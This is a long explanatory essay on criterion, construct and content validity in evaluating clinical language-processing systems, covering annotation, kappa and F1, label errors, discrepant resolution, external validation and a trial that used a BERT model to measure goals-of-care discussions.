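# Criterion, construct and content validity in the evaluation of clinical language-processing systems

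## What clinical text systems do and how they are scored

A clinical text system is software that extracts facts from medical notes, reports or conversations, sorts them into categories, or writes new text from them. These systems range from simple word lists to large language models. Researchers usually evaluate a system by comparing its output with a reference standard, meaning labels or texts that people, often clinicians, have produced for the same material. They report the result as one or more numbers, such as accuracy or F1. Validity, a term from psychological and educational testing, is the degree to which evidence supports what people conclude from a score. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) observe in *Text Psychometrics* that studies of psychological attributes in text mostly rely on a single check, agreement with human-coded labels, although the same researchers would never publish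 a questionnaire without testing it more broadly.

### Three tasks

Suppose a doctor writes this note: "Woman, 72, heart failure. Breathless three days. Stopped furosemide last week, dizzy. Denies chest pain. Sleeping badly since husband died, can't see the point."

Extraction turns a stated fact into a structured entry, here "furosemide: stopped". Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the context. A word list that contains "chest pain" matches this note although the patient has no chest pain, and a system that enters furosemide as a current drug has identified the drug but recorded the wrong status.

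Classification assigns the note, or the patient behind it, to a category. A system that screens for depression might output "possible depression: yes" even if the word "depression" appears nowhere in the note. Some classifiers choose between two answers, while others pick one of several categories or attach as many labels as apply. Related systems output a number, such as an estimate of the patient's total score on a depression questionnaire, and researchers report the average size of the errors. In all these cases, it matters whether the label describes the note or the patient. An annotator can decide from the text alone whether a note mentions low mood, but not whether the patient is depressed, because, as Low and colleagues point out, people have symptoms that they never mention.

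Summarisation produces new text, such as "72-year-old with heart failure, breathless after stopping furosemide for dizziness; bereaved, low mood, needs assessment." Many other summaries would serve equally well, so an exact match with a reference text is a poor measure of quality. Evaluators instead ask clinicians to rate the summary, or compute its similarity to one written by a clinician. BERTScore, for instance, matches the contextual vectors of the words in the two texts. A summary that didn't mention that the patient had stopped furosemide, probably the most useful fact in the note, would still share most of its words with a good one.

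### How annotators make a reference standard

People have to settle the right answers before they can score a system. *Assessing the Performance of Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems* (Canales, Menke and colleagues, 2021) describes how this was done for EHRead, a system that extracts diagnoses, tests and drugs from hospital records. Savana, the company that develops EHRead, employs several of the paper's authors. The project team drafted guidelines on what to mark and how to treat synonyms and negated mentions, had annotators try them on a small batch of records, and revised them. Two medical experts at each participating hospital then marked up the records without contact with each other or the project team. A third expert from the same hospital settled every disagreement between them. This produced a reference standard of 519 records for a study of asthma in Spain. Because the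 third expert reviewed only disagreements, a mistake that both annotators made would stay in the standard.

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is percent agreement, the share of items to which they gave the same label. It overstates their agreement when the label is rare. For example, if two annotators check 1,000 notes for an uncommon diagnosis, they might both mark the same 10 notes, each mark another 10 that the other does not, and leave the remaining 970 unmarked. They agree on 980 of the 1,000 notes, or 98%, but each marks only half of the notes that the other marks.

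Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator here says yes to 2% of notes. If they labelled notes at random at that rate, they would both say yes in 0.02 × 0.02 of cases and both say no in 0.98 × 0.98, for a chance agreement of 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Almost all of the 98% raw agreement came from notes to which both annotators said no.

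### From a confusion matrix to F1

Rare conditions cause the same problem when researchers score a system. Researchers usually start with a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of system answer and reference label. In this invented example, a system classifies 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a rare condition according to the reference standard.

| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
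|---|---|---|---|
| System: yes | 70 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 150 |
| System: no | 30 (false negatives) | 9,820 (true negatives) | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five common metrics follow from these four counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: (70 + 9,820) / 10,000 = 98.9%.
- Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 70 / 150 = 46.7%.
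- Recall, also called sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags: 70 / 100 = 70%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged: 9,820 / 9,900 = 99.2%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.467 × 0.70 / (0.467 + 0.70) = 0.56.

A program that answers "no" for every patient would be correct for 9,900 of the 10,000. Its accuracy would be 99.0%, slightly higher than the real system's, so ranking the two by accuracy would favor the program that never finds a case. Its specificity would be 100% and its recall zero. Its precision would be undefined because it flags no patients. F1 would be zero if calculated as twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives.

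F1 is calculated without true negatives, so the large number of healthy patients cannot inflate it. But it still depends on how common the condition is. If half of the 10,000 patients had it, the same software, with the same recall and specificity, would flag 3,500 true cases and only about 40 false ones. Precision would rise from 47% to 99% and F1 from 0.56 to 0.82. Sample size also matters, and for recall the relevant sample is the 100 true cases, not the 10,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 70% recall runs from about 60% to 79% by the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation for proportions that Canales and colleagues also use. They recommend calculating beforehand how many records an evaluation needs.

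F1 can also measure agreement between two annotators if one is treated as the reference and the other as the system. The pair with 10 shared marks and 20 unshared ones then has an F1 of 20/40, or 0.50. This is almost the same as their kappa, because kappa approaches F1 as the number of items that neither annotator marks grows. F1 is more practical when annotators mark phrases in running text, because it doesn't require a count of the phrases left unmarked, which nobody can give. Canales and colleagues chose F1 over kappa, which they thought generalised poorly.

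For mentions of asthma, their human annotators reached an F1 of 0.77 with each other, while the system reached 0.95 against the final reference standard. For total immunoglobulin E, a blood test used in allergy work-ups, the figures were 0.60 and 0.64. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling on system performance. Canales and colleagues use it as a target but acknowledge the dispute over whether it is a true limit. The asthma figures suggest that it is not. The most likely explanation is that the third expert corrected individual annotators' mistakes, so the system was scored against a cleaner standard than either annotator had supplied. The low agreement on immunoglobulin E indicates that either the guidelines were unclear or the variable was hard to identify, which makes a system's score against those labels hard to interpret.

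### Three kinds of validity

All of these figures compare a system's output with labels. Validity concerns what the figures justify concluding about a patient. Psychologists worked out the main distinctions within validity in the 1950s, for questionnaires and ability tests. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these distinctions with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from 1961 that scores the severity of depression. Depression is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly.

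Criterion validity is evidence that a score agrees with or predicts an outside measure that people accept as correct. A researcher might compare inventory scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses from the same week (concurrent validity), or check whether answers to the inventory's suicide question predict later attempts (predictive validity).

Construct validity is evidence that a score behaves as expected from the theory of the construct. Researchers need it when they accept no criterion as adequate. For example, scores on a depression inventory should correlate with other measures of depression (convergent evidence) and hardly at all with measures of unrelated attributes (discriminant evidence).

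Content validity is evidence that the items, words or cases in a test represent the whole concept. A 1982 study by Moran, cited by Alaa and colleagues, found that a depression inventory captured six of the nine diagnostic criteria for depression then in use, covered sleep and eating only in part, and omitted agitation.

The same correlation can count as criterion or as construct evidence. If everyone accepts a psychiatrist's diagnosis as the truth about a patient, its agreement with a depression inventory is criterion evidence. If the diagnosis is itself a fallible indicator of depression, the agreement is construct evidence. It shows only that the two indicators are correlated, and both could be wrong in the same way. The choice between these readings depends on what people accept as a criterion and can't be settled by calculation. Studies of clinical text systems that call their labels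 a "gold standard" seldom argue that the labels should be accepted as a criterion.

The terms come from the American Psychological Association (APA), where a committee worked from 1950 to 1954 on what qualities test developers should investigate before publishing a test. According to *History of the Standards*, the APA published the resulting *Technical Recommendations for Psychological Tests and Diagnostic Techniques* in 1954. It listed four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) grouped the predictive and concurrent types as "criterion-oriented", which reduced the four to the familiar three. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, trace the idea of construct validity to a subcommittee of Meehl and R. C. Challman that was considering projective techniques, a class of personality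 test that includes the Rorschach inkblots, although Alaa and colleagues credit the 1955 paper with introducing it. Their 1955 paper added the full argument for how to test a measure that has no accepted criterion.

Later theorists doubted that the types of validity were separate. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called the traditional division "fragmented and incomplete". Messick treated a correlation with a criterion and an expert's judgement of coverage as evidence about the same thing, the meaning of the score, and used "construct validity" to cover all such evidence, including the consequences of using the score. Messick also named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure is too narrow. For example, a depression classifier that responds only to words for sadness would miss patients who write about exhaustion. Construct-irrelevant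 variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the score, as when a classifier's output rises because a note follows a psychiatric clinic's template. Messick did not want to abolish the distinctions between types of validity, and they remain useful as names for kinds of evidence.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, described a more practical way to validate the use of a score. Whoever proposes the use should write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the test responses to the conclusion, then evaluate whether each is plausible. For example, a hospital might run a classifier over its notes and have a nurse phone every patient it flags for depression. This plan assumes that annotators labelled the notes correctly, that the classifier reproduces their labels on new notes, that what doctors write reflects how patients feel,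 and that a phone call helps. An F1 score from a fresh sample of notes is evidence about whether the classifier reproduces the labels, but not about the other three assumptions.

### Why no system is simply "validated"

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The asthma study illustrates this. For the drug combination salmeterol and fluticasone, EHRead had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.53. (The published table gives an F1 of 0.96, which must be a misprint, since those two values yield 0.69.) Human annotators found 147 mentions. The system detected 80, nearly all of them correct, and missed roughly 69. When the system finds the drug, the inference that the record mentions it is well supported, but when it finds nothing, the inference that the record does not mention it is poorly supported. A researcher who relied on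 the second inference to count prescriptions would report about half the true number. Since both inferences use the same software, variable and evaluation, the claim that such a system is "validated" can be true or false only if it names the inference.

Writers on clinical language processing also use the word both for measuring something about a patient with a system's output and for measuring something about a system with a test or metric. Low and colleagues call the first "Text Psychometrics", which assesses people through what they write, and the second "AI psychometrics", which assesses the models themselves. Alaa and colleagues treat a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, as a psychological test whose subject is a language model. Messick's framework covers both uses, since it allows scores to describe objects and institutions as well as persons.

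| | Measuring a patient | Measuring a system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A patient | A language model |
| Instrument | A depression classifier, applied to the patient's notes | MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions |
| Score | The classifier's output for that patient | Share of questions the model answers correctly |
| Construct | Depression | Medical knowledge |
| Possible criterion | A diagnosis from a clinical interview | The model's accuracy on real patient cases |

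Clinical software can be the instrument used to assess a patient or the subject assessed by a benchmark. F1 makes these two roles easy to confuse. An F1 of 0.90 for a depression classifier measures how closely the classifier reproduces a set of labels. It is evidence about patients only if we assume that the labels reflect who is depressed. Similarity metrics for summaries also assess the system, and evaluators need to establish whether higher scores correspond to better summaries.

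The same language model can be either the subject of a measurement or the instrument. When a researcher gives the model the Beck inventory and records its answers, the score describes the model, but when the model rates a patient's diary for depression, the score is supposed to describe the patient. Evidence that supports one of these uses does not support the other.

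## Criterion validity: what agreement with reference labels shows

A paper that reports an F1 of 0.90 for a clinical text system often goes on to recommend the system for screening or research. That step is an argument. Written out in the way Kane proposed, it runs roughly as follows:

Observation: On a set of test notes, the system's answers agree closely with the reference labels.

Premise 1: The labels are correct.

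Premise 2: The labels record what the user of the system wants to know.

Premise 3: The test notes resemble the notes that the system will meet in use.

Conclusion: The system works.

The F1 score supports only the observation. Evidence for the premises has to come from how the annotators worked, what question they were answering, and where the notes came from. Whether 0.90 is high enough depends on how common the condition is and how serious each kind of error is.

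### When the labels are wrong

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and that the labels have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The annotators correctly label 160 of the 200 true cases and miss 40. They also wrongly label 40 of the other 800 patients (5%) as having the condition.

| | Label: present | Label: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 160 | 40 | 200 |
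| Condition absent | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A perfect system flags exactly the 200 patients who have the condition. Scored against the annotators' labels, it gets 160 true positives. The 40 cases the annotators missed count as false positives, and the 40 unaffected patients they labelled as having the condition count as false negatives. Precision and recall are both 160/200, so F1 is 0.80. A system that copies the annotators' labels, including the mistakes, has an F1 of 1.00 against those labels but 0.80 against the patients' true status.

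Real systems fall somewhere between these two. A system might find 90% of the true cases with 95% specificity, which is better than the annotators, and make errors unrelated to theirs. It would flag 220 patients, of whom 146 are labeled positive. Its measured F1 would be 0.70, although its true F1 would be 0.86. A team that chose between this system and the copy by F1 would pick the copy by a wide margin.

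How much a system copies its annotators' mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (2019) distinguishes classification noise from reference bias, a consistent tendency to misclassify in one direction. Reference bias can arise, for example, when several clinicians rely on the same deficient source or can see the diagnoses others have already made. A system trained on annotators' labels can't learn a general rule from their random mistakes, but it can learn their habits. If the annotators always read "query pneumonia" as a diagnosis of pneumonia, the system will probably do the same and be scored as correct against test labels from the same annotators. Noise in the labels therefore tends to lower a good system's score, while shared habits raise it. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for assessing clinical AI,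 describes a more worrying version, in which a model appears accurate because it reproduces historical clinical bias rather than detecting disease.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived formulas for recovering a test's true sensitivity and specificity when those of the reference standard are known. But a text system's errors may follow the labels' errors, and a correction that assumes they don't can then be wrong. Under that assumption, the system flags a share s of true cases and a share f of other patients, whatever the label. From the table, the number of patients whom both the system and the labels mark should then be 160s + 40f, and the number whom only the system marks should be 40s + 760f. For the perfect system these counts are 160 and 40, which correctly gives s = 1 and f = 0. For the copy they are 200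 and 0, which gives a sensitivity of 127% and a negative false positive rate. These impossible values expose the bad assumption, but a system that copied only some of the errors could yield a plausible number that was wrong.

Correlated errors can also bias comparisons between systems. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a simulation in which the estimated difference in sensitivity and specificity between two tests was strongly biased only when the errors of one test, but not the other, were strongly correlated with those of the reference standard. This pattern is likely when a classifier trained on a hospital's own labels is compared with a general language model that had no access to them.

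Imperfect labels are still useful. The labels in the example are wrong for 80 of 1,000 patients, so a system's measured accuracy can differ from its true accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and the measured gap between two systems can differ from the true gap by at most 16. A larger measured gap therefore means that one system is more accurate. Label mistakes can distort F1 more, and it moved by 20 points for both the perfect system and the copy, because the 80 mistakes weigh more heavily once the true negatives are left out. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of language models that read breast cancer pathology reports. In one, by Liu and colleagues, a small Llama model fine-tuned for the task got every field right in 91.5% of reports, while a medical model called PMC-Llama did so in 4.8%,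 a gap too large for any plausible rate of labelling mistakes to explain.

Reference labels also require fewer resources than the alternatives. The asthma study by Canales and colleagues needed only 87 records from each hospital. Once the labels exist, developers can rescore every new version of the software against them the same day, which they couldn't do with new patient interviews. Few methods are better for catching a broken system or a change that made a working one worse.

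However, readers can use the 8-point bound only if they know roughly how often the labels are wrong, and published studies are a poor guide to that. *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* (2025), a review of 28 studies on radiology reports, rates the reference standard as a high risk of bias in two studies and an unclear risk in 20, where there were doubts about annotator agreement. Shankar and colleagues rated four of the nine studies they assessed as unclear for similar reasons.

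### Re-reviewing only the disagreements

Teams that distrust their labels often ask an expert to review the cases where the system and the label differ. This improves the labels but biases the score upward. Every disagreement was first counted as a system error, so the score stays the same if the expert sides with the label and rises if the expert sides with the system. Only cases where the system and the label agree on a wrong answer could lower the score, and the expert doesn't review those.

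The size of the bias depends on how many errors the system and the annotators share. The system above, with 90% sensitivity and errors unrelated to the annotators', disagrees with the labels on 128 patients and shares the annotators' error on only 6. A flawless expert who settled the 128 disagreements would raise its F1 from 0.70 to 0.87, very close to the true 0.86, so re-review does more good than harm here. Now suppose a system with the same accuracy makes only mistakes that the annotators also made. It disagrees with the labels on just 20 patients, all of them true cases that the annotators missed. The expert sides with the system every time, and F1 rises from 0.95 to 1.00 even though the system is still wrong about 60 patients.

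In diagnostic testing, this practice is called discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered it enough of a problem to give it an appendix in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a review of methods for use without a gold standard, researchers typically advise against the practice because it produces biased estimates.

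*Ensemble-based label adjudication (EBLA)* (2026), a method for validating physiological measurements, does rely on agreements, however, because two sources with sufficiently independent errors will seldom make the same mistake. The first calculation above supports this, since only 6 of 872 agreements were mistaken. But it is doubtful that errors are sufficiently independent in clinical text. A sensor and a human observer work from different signals, whereas a language model and an annotator read the same sentence, and a misleading sentence may well mislead both.

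*Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) gives an example of this. The team had a human expert and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each extract 51 features from scanned reports. Where the two agreed, the team accepted the answer as true. A physician blinded to the source of each answer settled the rest. Against this standard, GPT-4o scored 96.1% and the human 95.4%. Either could be marked wrong only where they disagreed. Each disagreement meant at least one error, and the two error rates add up to 8.5%, so the physician can have seen at most about 360 of the 4,232 extractions. The team acknowledged a small chance that both were wrong where they agreed.

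Shankar and colleagues call this potential incorporation bias, because GPT-4o's output was used to create the reference labels it was scored against. If the human and GPT-4o make the same mistake, both are marked correct, which inflates both scores but doesn't change the 0.7-point difference between them. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that scored 94.7%, was not used to create the labels, so it was marked wrong whenever it was right and the other two shared a mistake. Some of GPT-4o's lead over it may therefore come from the way the team built the labels.

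A more extreme example appears in *The use of natural language processing for the identification of ageing syndromes* (Osman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a review of 22 studies on conditions such as falls, delirium and dementia. One delirium study counted patients as having delirium if they met any of three criteria, one of which was detection by an algorithm called NLP-CAM. The study appears to have been testing this same algorithm. If so, the algorithm could not have produced a false positive, because every patient it flagged was counted as having delirium.

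The remedy is to recheck some of the agreements as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* shows that a sample is enough and gives formulas for choosing its size. In the example with shared errors, the system and the labels both flag the same 200 patients, 40 of them wrongly. An expert who rechecked a random 50 of those patients would find about ten errors, showing that the score of 1.00 was too high. Where no such check is possible, more modest wording helps. For laboratory tests without a true gold standard, the preferred terms in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) are positive and negative agreement, because "sensitivity" and "specificity" could mislead.

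### What the doctor thought and what the patient had

Even flawless labels may measure something other than what an evaluation is meant to test. Nicholson, Tate and colleagues (2011), in *What does validation of cases in electronic record databases mean?*, examined how researchers check the diagnosis codes in British general practice records. Reviews had reported that about 90% of coded diagnoses were "validated". In most of the studies reviewed, researchers had used a questionnaire or further records from the practice to confirm that the general practitioner thought the patient had the condition. Establishing whether the patient actually had it requires evidence from outside the practice, such as a histology report, a specialist's opinion or a disease registry.

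Nicholson and colleagues call the first check confirmation, or internal validation, and the second external validation. (Machine learning researchers use "external validation" to mean a test on data from another institution.) Which check a study needs depends on its purpose. The GP's opinion is the right criterion for research on how GPs manage a condition once they have diagnosed it, but a study of how many people develop the disease may need to establish whether patients actually have it.

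A text system adds two links to this chain, the annotator's reading of the note and the system's match with the annotator's label, and F1 measures only that match. In 18 of the 22 studies that Osman and colleagues reviewed, the reference standard was a person's reading of the text. A high F1 against that standard is a good reason to let software replace someone who reads notes, but a much weaker reason to believe that the software finds the patients with delirium. Osman and colleagues note that non-specialist staff are likely to underdiagnose ageing syndromes, and that the notes may not capture even the ones they do diagnose.

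The usual checks are also weakest at detecting missed cases. A researcher who starts from patients with a diagnosis code and confirms each one will not find patients who have the disease but not the code. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that only half of patients with HIV had the diagnosis coded in their primary care record, and they suggest that doctors may put stigmatising diagnoses in free text to keep them out of summaries. The opposite error occurs when a doctor codes a tentative diagnosis, later rules it out and leaves the code in place. The choice of codes also affects estimates of incidence, which varied sevenfold for rheumatoid arthritis, largely because of differences between code lists.

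Nicholson and colleagues hoped that language processing would find patients whose diagnosis appears only in the text. It can, but if diagnosis codes serve as the reference labels, every uncoded patient whom the system correctly finds counts as a false positive, as happens with the perfect system in the worked example. One of the studies of falls in Osman and colleagues' review used recorded codes as its comparator.

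Velupillai, Suominen and colleagues (2018) also observe, in *Using clinical Natural Language Processing for health outcomes research*, that developers typically evaluate systems on words, sentences or documents, while clinical researchers study patients and populations. Scores at one level do not carry over to the other. One dementia study in Osman and colleagues' review covered 5.66 million notes from 44,674 patients, or about 127 notes each. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of notes, and a single flag counted a patient as a case, a patient without dementia who had 127 notes would have a 72% chance of being counted, assuming independent errors. Under the same assumptions, recall would be higher for patients than for notes. A system that detected 70% of the notes mentioning a diagnosis would detect 97% of the patients with three such notes. In practice errors cluster, because doctors paste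 old text into new notes and a system that misreads a phrase once will misread it again. The patient-level figures would therefore differ less from the note-level ones, but the gap could still be large, and measuring it requires labelling patients.

### Whether the test notes resemble the notes in use

Most developers hold back a random part of their notes for testing, so the test notes come from the same hospital, doctors and templates as the training notes. External validation means testing on notes from an institution that contributed nothing to development, and reviewers have found for years that few studies do it. Kersloot, van Putten and colleagues (2020), in *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts*, reviewed systems that link clinical text to standard medical vocabularies. The developers of 23 of these systems claimed that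 their algorithm was generalisable, but only 5 of the 23 had tested the claim on outside data.

The latest figures come from three reviews published in 2026. The largest, *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues), found 226 studies, of which 71% used notes from a single institution and none used notes from more than one country. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction* covers urological cancers, and *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* covers language models combined with explicit rules or knowledge bases.

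| Review | Subject | Studies with external validation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kersloot and colleagues, 2020 | Linking text to vocabularies | 9 of 77 | 12% |
| Osman and colleagues, 2024 | Ageing syndromes | 4 of 22 | 18% |
| *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction*, 2026 | Urological cancers | 2 of 14 | 14% |
| *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, 2026 | Language models with rules or knowledge bases | 9 of 21 | 43% |
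| Kayira and colleagues, 2026 | Cancer notes | 21 of 226 | 9% |
| Shankar and colleagues, 2026 | Breast pathology reports | 1 of 9 | 11% |

The reviews cover different kinds of system, so the table can't show a trend, but the share is below a fifth in all but one small, recent group of studies. Kayira and colleagues ended their search in March 2024 and found only two studies that used large language models. Shankar and colleagues searched to December 2025 for only such studies and got much the same result. The share also depends on how a review defines external validation. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026) gives the highest figure, 12 out of 19, but it mostly counts studies in which clinicians rated the output. Shankar and colleagues used a stricter definition and classed a study with data from four hospitals as internal, because its developers had pooled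 the data before splitting it.

A study by Hart and colleagues provides the clearest figures in Shankar and colleagues' review on how much performance falls when the notes change. Hart and colleagues tested six models first on synthetic cases and then on real pathology reports, and accuracy dropped by 11 to 32 percentage points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 99.0% to 87.7%. Part of that drop is an artefact, because only the synthetic score included cases where the right answer was that a finding was absent. On recall alone, the model fell from 97.8% to 87.7%, or about ten points. A move between two hospitals might reduce performance less than this move from synthetic to real reports.

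External validation may matter somewhat less for a general language model that is prompted without further training, because the model has not been fitted to local templates. It still matters, because developers usually adjust the prompt until it works on the notes they have, and the resulting score describes only how the model did on those notes. Success at one other hospital is limited in the same way. For a hospital deciding whether to install a system, a labelled sample of its own recent notes is more direct evidence than any published test. Shankar and colleagues recommend this kind of local study before deployment, followed by monitoring.

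### Criteria that come later

The labels discussed so far describe a patient at the time of the note, so agreement with them is concurrent validity. In the first of Low and colleagues' two studies, for example, the criterion was the label a crisis counsellor gave each conversation as soon as it ended. Predictive validity, by contrast, requires a later criterion.

Low and colleagues prefer the term "prospective validity" to "predictive validity" because "predict" has two meanings. Psychologists often use it for any association, including one they found by fitting a model to the data in hand. In machine learning, a model predicts only if it gives the right answer for cases it didn't see during training. A classifier tested on unseen notes against labels from the same day predicts in the machine learning sense but has only concurrent validity.

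A criterion recorded later has a large advantage over an annotator's labels. An annotator and a system read the same text and may misread it in the same way, but that misreading can't affect a readmission that another department records months afterwards. This holds only if the later event is recorded from other evidence.

In their second study, Low and colleagues tested whether software can predict early in a conversation whether it will end with a call to the emergency services. They used conversations from Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit whose trained volunteers counsel people by text message. Counsellors ask in turn about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means, and whether the person intends to act within 48 hours. If the risk seems high, they bring in a supervisor, who may contact the emergency services if the person is in immediate danger and can't agree on a safety plan. Low and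 colleagues compared conversations that ended with such a call to conversations in which the texter expressed a wish to die but had no plan, means or timeframe.

Their model measures how closely phrases in the conversation resemble the entries in a lexicon of 49 suicide risk factors that clinicians had checked. It feeds these scores, along with simple measures such as who writes more, into a set of decision trees. Because emergency calls are rare, the team trained the model on 3,500 conversations, half of them emergency cases, to keep it from favouring the common answer. They left the test set unbalanced, with 206 emergency cases among 2,358 conversations (9%).

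Because there were so few positive cases, Low and colleagues emphasise the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A model that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of positive cases. Their model scored about 0.52 on the first part of the conversation and 0.62 on all of it, and it did nearly as well with three quarters. They describe these scores as 2.4 and 2.8 times a chance level of 0.22, but in a test set with 9% positive cases, chance would be about 0.09. The model clearly beat guessing with either baseline, and if 9% is right, it did better than they claim, at roughly six and seven times chance.

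The claim that it did so early is less well supported. The cut-offs were 28, 43 and 64 messages, the quartiles of conversation length in the training set, so about a quarter of those conversations had ended by the first cut-off and three quarters by the last. For many texters, the "early" prediction must have used the complete conversation, which would help explain why results at 64 messages resembled the final ones. Emergency cases may run longer than average, which would weaken this objection.

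The choice of groups also made the task easier. Mentions of lethal means were the most useful feature, well ahead of overdose and other substance use, but the comparison group consisted of people without access to means, so the groups differed on this feature partly by design. The study excluded people between the two groups, who might have a plan but no means. They are presumably the hardest to judge, and a system in service would have to assess such people every day.

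Finally, the criterion was a supervisor's decision. The result counts as predictive validity for that decision, and could be useful to a service that wanted to alert supervisors sooner. Nicholson and colleagues' distinction applies again if the result is treated as a measure of suicide risk. The decision reflected the supervisor's opinion that the texter was in danger, which was based on the same conversation that the model processed. Nobody tracked which texters later attempted suicide, so the study offers only construct evidence about suicide risk.

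## Why the same F1 can suffice for one use and fail another

Even if the labels are correct and the test notes resemble those in use, an F1 of 0.82 doesn't show whether a system is good enough, because that depends on what people will do with its output and how badly each kind of mistake will affect them. A trial in which a language model helped to measure the outcome illustrates how to judge this.

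### Goals-of-care discussions as a trial outcome

Doctors who treat seriously ill patients are supposed to ask what each patient wants from treatment, such as more time or more comfort, but these goals-of-care discussions often don't happen. *Intervention to promote communication about goals of care for hospitalized patients* (Curtis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether emailing a patient's clinicians a one-page guide with suggestions for starting the conversation would make these discussions more common. The trial was pragmatic, meaning it ran under ordinary care conditions, and included 2,512 patients at three hospitals. The clinicians of half the patients received the guide. The outcome was whether a clinician documented a discussion within 30 days.

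Goals-of-care discussions are hard to extract from records. The definition excluded notes that recorded only a decision about resuscitation, and a search for the phrase "goals of care" found 38.3% of the notes that contained a discussion. Reading all 44,324 notes would have taken about 3,000 hours.

Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, describe the alternative, a medical version of the language model BERT that they fine-tuned on 4,642 labelled notes from an earlier pilot trial. The software splits each note into short passages and estimates the probability that each contains a discussion. A patient's score is the highest probability among their passages, and the patient counts as positive if it exceeds a chosen threshold.

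To validate the model, four people read all 2,480 notes of 159 trial patients without knowing each patient's trial arm. They found discussions for 54 patients. The team had deliberately included many patients with dementia, and the share with a discussion was 36% after correcting for this. The best patient-level F1 was 0.82, at a threshold with 82.5% sensitivity and 89.2% specificity. This F1 is slightly inflated because the threshold was the one that worked best on the same 159 patients.

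### How misclassification weakens a trial

If p is the true share of patients with a documented discussion, the share that the system reports is:

reported share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The two terms are the true cases that the system finds and the other patients whom it wrongly flags. If the error rates are the same in both arms, subtracting one arm's reported share from the other's gives:

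reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × d

where d is the true difference. For this model the factor is 0.825 + 0.892 − 1, or 0.717. A guide that raised the share of patients with a discussion by 10 percentage points would appear to raise it by about 7.

The chance variation between the arms doesn't shrink with the difference, so a real effect becomes harder to distinguish from luck. Lee and colleagues calculated that if 33.5% of patients in the control arm had a discussion, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.4 points with perfect measurement. With the model's errors, the true difference would have to be 7.6 points for the same chance of detection. Dividing 5.4 by 0.717 gives 7.5, and the calculated figure is slightly higher because false positives move the reported shares closer to 50%, where chance variation is largest.

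By the same arithmetic, misclassification lowers the chance of detecting a true difference of 5.4 points from 80% to about 52%, and restoring it to 80% would take roughly 4,900 patients instead of 2,512. The original plan, for 2,000 patients, did not allow for misclassification because the model was still in development when the trial began.

Whether an F1 of 0.82 was good enough therefore depended on the size of the effect. In an earlier hospital pilot, a similar guide had raised the share of patients with a discussion from 8% to 21%. The model alone would have been adequate for detecting a 13-point effect like that one, but it would have missed a 5-point effect about half the time.

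### Human review of flagged passages

The team chose to have three research coordinators, who did not know the patient's arm, check the passages the model flagged. They lowered the threshold so that the model would miss fewer discussions, which also produced more false alarms. The model flagged 22,187 of 2.64 million passages, or 0.8%. The coordinators could stop at the first confirmed discussion for each patient, so they read only 7,494 passages, which took 34.3 hours.

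Lee and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of this procedure at 92.6% and assumed its specificity was 100%, since a person had confirmed every positive. The smallest difference that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting fell from 7.6 to 5.7 points, close to the 5.4 of a full manual review. Most of the gain came from removing false positives. If sensitivity had stayed at 82.5%, perfect specificity alone would have lowered the smallest detectable difference to about 6.2 points.

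When reviewers check only the passages a model flags, nobody reads the rest. Review can even lower sensitivity at a given threshold. If a patient's real discussion scores below the threshold but the model mistakenly flags an unrelated passage, the model alone would classify the patient correctly by accident, whereas a reviewer would reject the flagged passage and record no discussion. This kind of review does avoid the bias of rechecking only the disagreements between a system and its labels, because reviewers correct the system's output, not the labels used to score it.

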